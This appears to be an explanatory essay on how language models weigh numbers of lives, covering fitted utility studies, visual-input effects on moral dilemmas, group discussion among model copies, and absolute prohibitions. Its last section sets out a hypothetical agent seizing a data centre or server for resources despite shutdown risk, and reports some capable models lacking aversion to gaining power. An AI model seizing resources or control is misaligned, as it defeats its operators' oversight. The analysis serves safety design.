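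For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, utilities remained highly correlated across many other variations, including translation into six other languages, typing errors, rephrased requests, relabelled options and long passages about software placed before the questions. The general ranking therefore depends little on how the questions are presented. However, two sets of utilities can be highly correlated across a long and varied list while differing by 0.2 on a particular pair of items. When the slope is shallow, a difference of that size is enough to change an exchange rate severalfold.

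Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labeled "A". It consistently took the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. The researchers infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over the two orders treats such answers as a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate.

When the choice is between human lives, a model might answer "A" for another reason. Its company may have trained it not to rank people by nationality, and it may answer "A" because the prompt doesn't let it decline. The data would then look the same whether the model values the lives equally or refuses to compare them. Adding a few people to one group could distinguish these cases, since a model that values the lives equally should switch to the larger group, while one that refuses to compare them should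 keep answering "A".

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them with systems that can reason at length before they answer. A prompt that allows only one letter gives a model no room to work through the numbers in writing. The exchange rates are therefore an uncertain guide to how current models would respond, especially when they can reason before answering.

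Developers can also change these preferences with further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of simulated citizens, whose ages, jobs and incomes came from United States census data. On questions it had not seen in training, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Such training might not correct a model's poor response to the number of people harmed, because real people often show scope insensitivity, and a model trained on their votes, or on a simulation of them, might learn it too.

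### What the curve predicts about risk

Suppose, despite these doubts, that a model's utility for saving N lives is ln(N) and that it maximises expected utility. It would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin flip that saves either one person or a hundred, because the average of ln(1) and ln(100) is ln(10). The coin flip saves 50.5 people on average. An additive agent would prefer a gamble between saving one and saving a hundred to saving ten for certain if the chance of saving a hundred were above about 9%.

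The result changes if the logarithm applies to deaths. If 101 people are in danger in the same example, saving ten means 91 deaths, and the coin flip leads to either 100 deaths or one.

| Measure | Ten saved for certain | Coin flip | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of lives saved, N | 10 | 50.5 | Coin flip |
| Value of lives saved, ln(N) | 2.30 | 2.30 | Neither |
| Disvalue of deaths, ln(1+n) | 4.52 | 2.65 | Coin flip |

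A curve fitted to descriptions of benefits does not show how the same model would respond to descriptions of deaths. Also, ln(N) is undefined when N is zero, so it cannot be used to evaluate the most familiar kind of rescue gamble, in which everyone dies if the attempt fails.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models combine utilities and probabilities in this way by comparing a model's fitted utility for a lottery with the average utility of its possible results. The lotteries included an even chance of $100 or nothing and an election whose probabilities the model had to estimate. The gap between the two utilities was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between its size and a model's score on a test of general knowledge.

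That trend makes it more plausible that a capable model would weigh risks consistently. But some gap remains, and a model that is consistent about money may not be consistent about lives. Researchers would learn more by asking models about rescues with different chances of success than by extending the curve. For example, they could offer a model a choice between saving ten people for certain and a gamble that saves either one or a hundred, then see whether it switches to the gamble when the chance of saving a hundred is nearer 9% or 50%.

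A model's answers may also differ from what it does as an agent. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some predictive power beyond the A-or-B format. But these questions were still hypothetical, so they didn't test how a model acts when its choices have real effects.

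### Lives saved against lives sacrificed

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of victims more directly in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They gave six vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, dilemmas in which an action would save some people by sacrificing others. The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1, and they held the characters' other features fixed so that only the numbers would matter.

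Each dilemma came in three forms. In the first, the model read a short description. In the second, it received a picture that resembled a video game scene and contained the text of the dilemma. It described the picture, including any words in it, and then answered from that description. In the third, it answered directly from the picture.

When given text, most models rarely chose to act if acting would kill more people than it saved. Their willingness to act followed an S-shaped curve, rising sharply as the ratio of people saved to people killed increased. With LLaMA-3.2-90B, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 at a ratio of 1:10 to 0.6 at 10:1. When the model received a picture instead of text, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio.

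All the models could transcribe the text embedded in the pictures with more than 95% similarity, so the difference was not simply a failure to read it. Extra detail is not a good explanation either, because the models responded to their own written descriptions much as they did to the short text. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something in the models like people's fast, intuitive judgment. The models' choices alone cannot establish that, but they show that the form of the input can change how much numbers matter. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent across the three forms, so greater scale may help.

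This instability makes it hard to attribute a single valuation of lives to such a model. If LLaMA's choices came from a fixed function V, the same deaths should have mattered equally in text and in pictures. The model may respond flatly to a picture because it fails to use a number it can read, so a flat response doesn't show that the model treats the tenth death as adding almost nothing.

An S-shaped curve doesn't show that a model counts deaths additively. An additive agent and a logarithmic one both think that five deaths are worse than one, so both should favour acting whenever it saves more people than it kills. To distinguish them, researchers could keep the ratio of people saved to people killed at 5:1 and vary the total number of people. The table shows how much worse each agent considers letting the larger group die than sacrificing the smaller one.

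| Lives saved and sacrificed | V = n | V = ln(1+n) | V = n/(n+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.242 |
| 500 and 100 | 400 | 1.60 | 0.071 |
| 50,000 and 10,000 | 40,000 | 1.61 | 0.0008 |

Suppose an agent also regards killing as bad in itself, by an amount that doesn't depend on how many people are killed. Under the additive rule, it should become more willing to act as the scale grows. Under the logarithmic rule, its willingness should soon stop rising, and under the saturating rule it should fall. If the agent instead objects to each killing separately, its objection also grows with the number sacrificed, and the experiment would have to measure that objection.

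Models can also become more willing to sacrifice someone for reasons that have little to do with the number of people affected. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three over six rounds, then compared the copies' ratings with those of a model that had considered the dilemmas alone. After discussion, all six models tested rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

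Human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research attributes to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less concern about breaking moral norms or greater impartiality between strangers and people the agent knows. A system of several cooperating models might therefore choose to save the larger group more often than any of those models would alone, without being any better at distinguishing five deaths from fifty.

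### Weighing numbers and refusing outright

A flat response can also come from a rule. An agent that must never kill should refuse at every ratio, even a million to one, however bad it thinks a million deaths are. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.6-34B seemed to follow such a rule in response to text, where it acted with a probability of only about 0.1, but not in response to pictures, where it almost always acted, whatever the ratio.

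An agent with a fixed prohibition first removes every option that breaks the rule, then compares the remaining ones by their expected disvalue. A very large penalty for breaking the rule would not have the same effect. If killing someone counts as a million extra deaths, an agent should still kill to save two million people. An infinite penalty would avoid that, but any action with any chance of killing someone, including driving an ambulance, would then have infinite expected disvalue. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that fixed moral constraints are awkward to express as utilities for this reason.

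Numbers can still help define a prohibition. A developer might forbid a model to help anyone build a weapon that could kill more than a thousand people. The model uses the number to decide whether the rule covers a request, but does not weigh the possible deaths against the benefits of helping. It should refuse even if the user claims that demonstrating the weapon would prevent a war and save a billion people.

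An absolute prohibition protects against a user who invents enormous stakes to get dangerous help, because the model refuses however many lives the user says are at stake. But the model will also refuse in the rare case where the claim is true. A rule against causing mass deaths also gives no guidance to the rescue dispatcher, who must leave one group without help and breaks no prohibition by choosing either. Such an agent needs prohibitions on a few kinds of action and a way to value the options those prohibitions permit.

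### Why a safe agent's goals might level off

Engineers may want an AI agent's goals to have diminishing returns for a reason unrelated to the ethics of repeated harm. Suppose an agent aims to accumulate some resource. It can do its assigned work and receive 10 units, or try to seize a data centre. If it succeeds, it gets a million units, and if it fails, its operators shut it down and it gets nothing.

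| Utility of x units | Doing the work | Attempt with a 1% chance of success | Attempt with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| ln(1+x) | 2.40 | 0.14 | 2.76 |
| x/(x+10) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

An agent with linear utility would make the attempt in both cases. An agent with logarithmic utility would make it at 20% but not at 1%. An agent with the bounded utility would prefer its assigned work unless the attempt was more likely than not to succeed, even if the prize were a billion units.

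A goal with diminishing returns limits what an agent can gain by taking over, so it could be useful even if training fails to give the agent good values. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models' fitted utilities mostly show a strong aversion to gaining power by force, but they found exceptions among capable models. Diminishing returns would offer some protection against such models.

The protection depends on the agent having something to lose. If it expects its operators to shut it down whatever it does, the safe option is worth 0 to it, and a risky option with even a 1% chance of success is worth more. A bounded agent might also seize resources to make a small reward more certain. If its work has a 99% chance of success and taking control of a poorly guarded server would raise that to 99.9%, the limit on its utility does not stop it from taking the server.

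This argument concerns how much the agent should want more of whatever it is pursuing. It doesn't imply that later victims matter less, and applying the same curve to the people the agent harms could make it more dangerous. Suppose an action would raise the agent's reward from 10 units to 20, which adds 0.17 under the bounded utility, but has a 1% chance of killing a million people. If n deaths have a disvalue of n/(n+10), the expected harm is 0.01, and the agent goes ahead. If each death instead counts as 0.001, with no limit on the total, the expected harm is 10, and the agent refuses.

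A designer can combine a bounded reward for the agent's task with an additive measure of the harm it does to people. This makes the agent cautious about pursuing its task to extremes and about causing large accidents. It also leaves the agent open to fanaticism, where tiny chances of enormous harm may dominate its decisions, so the designer still needs an answer to Pascal's mugging.
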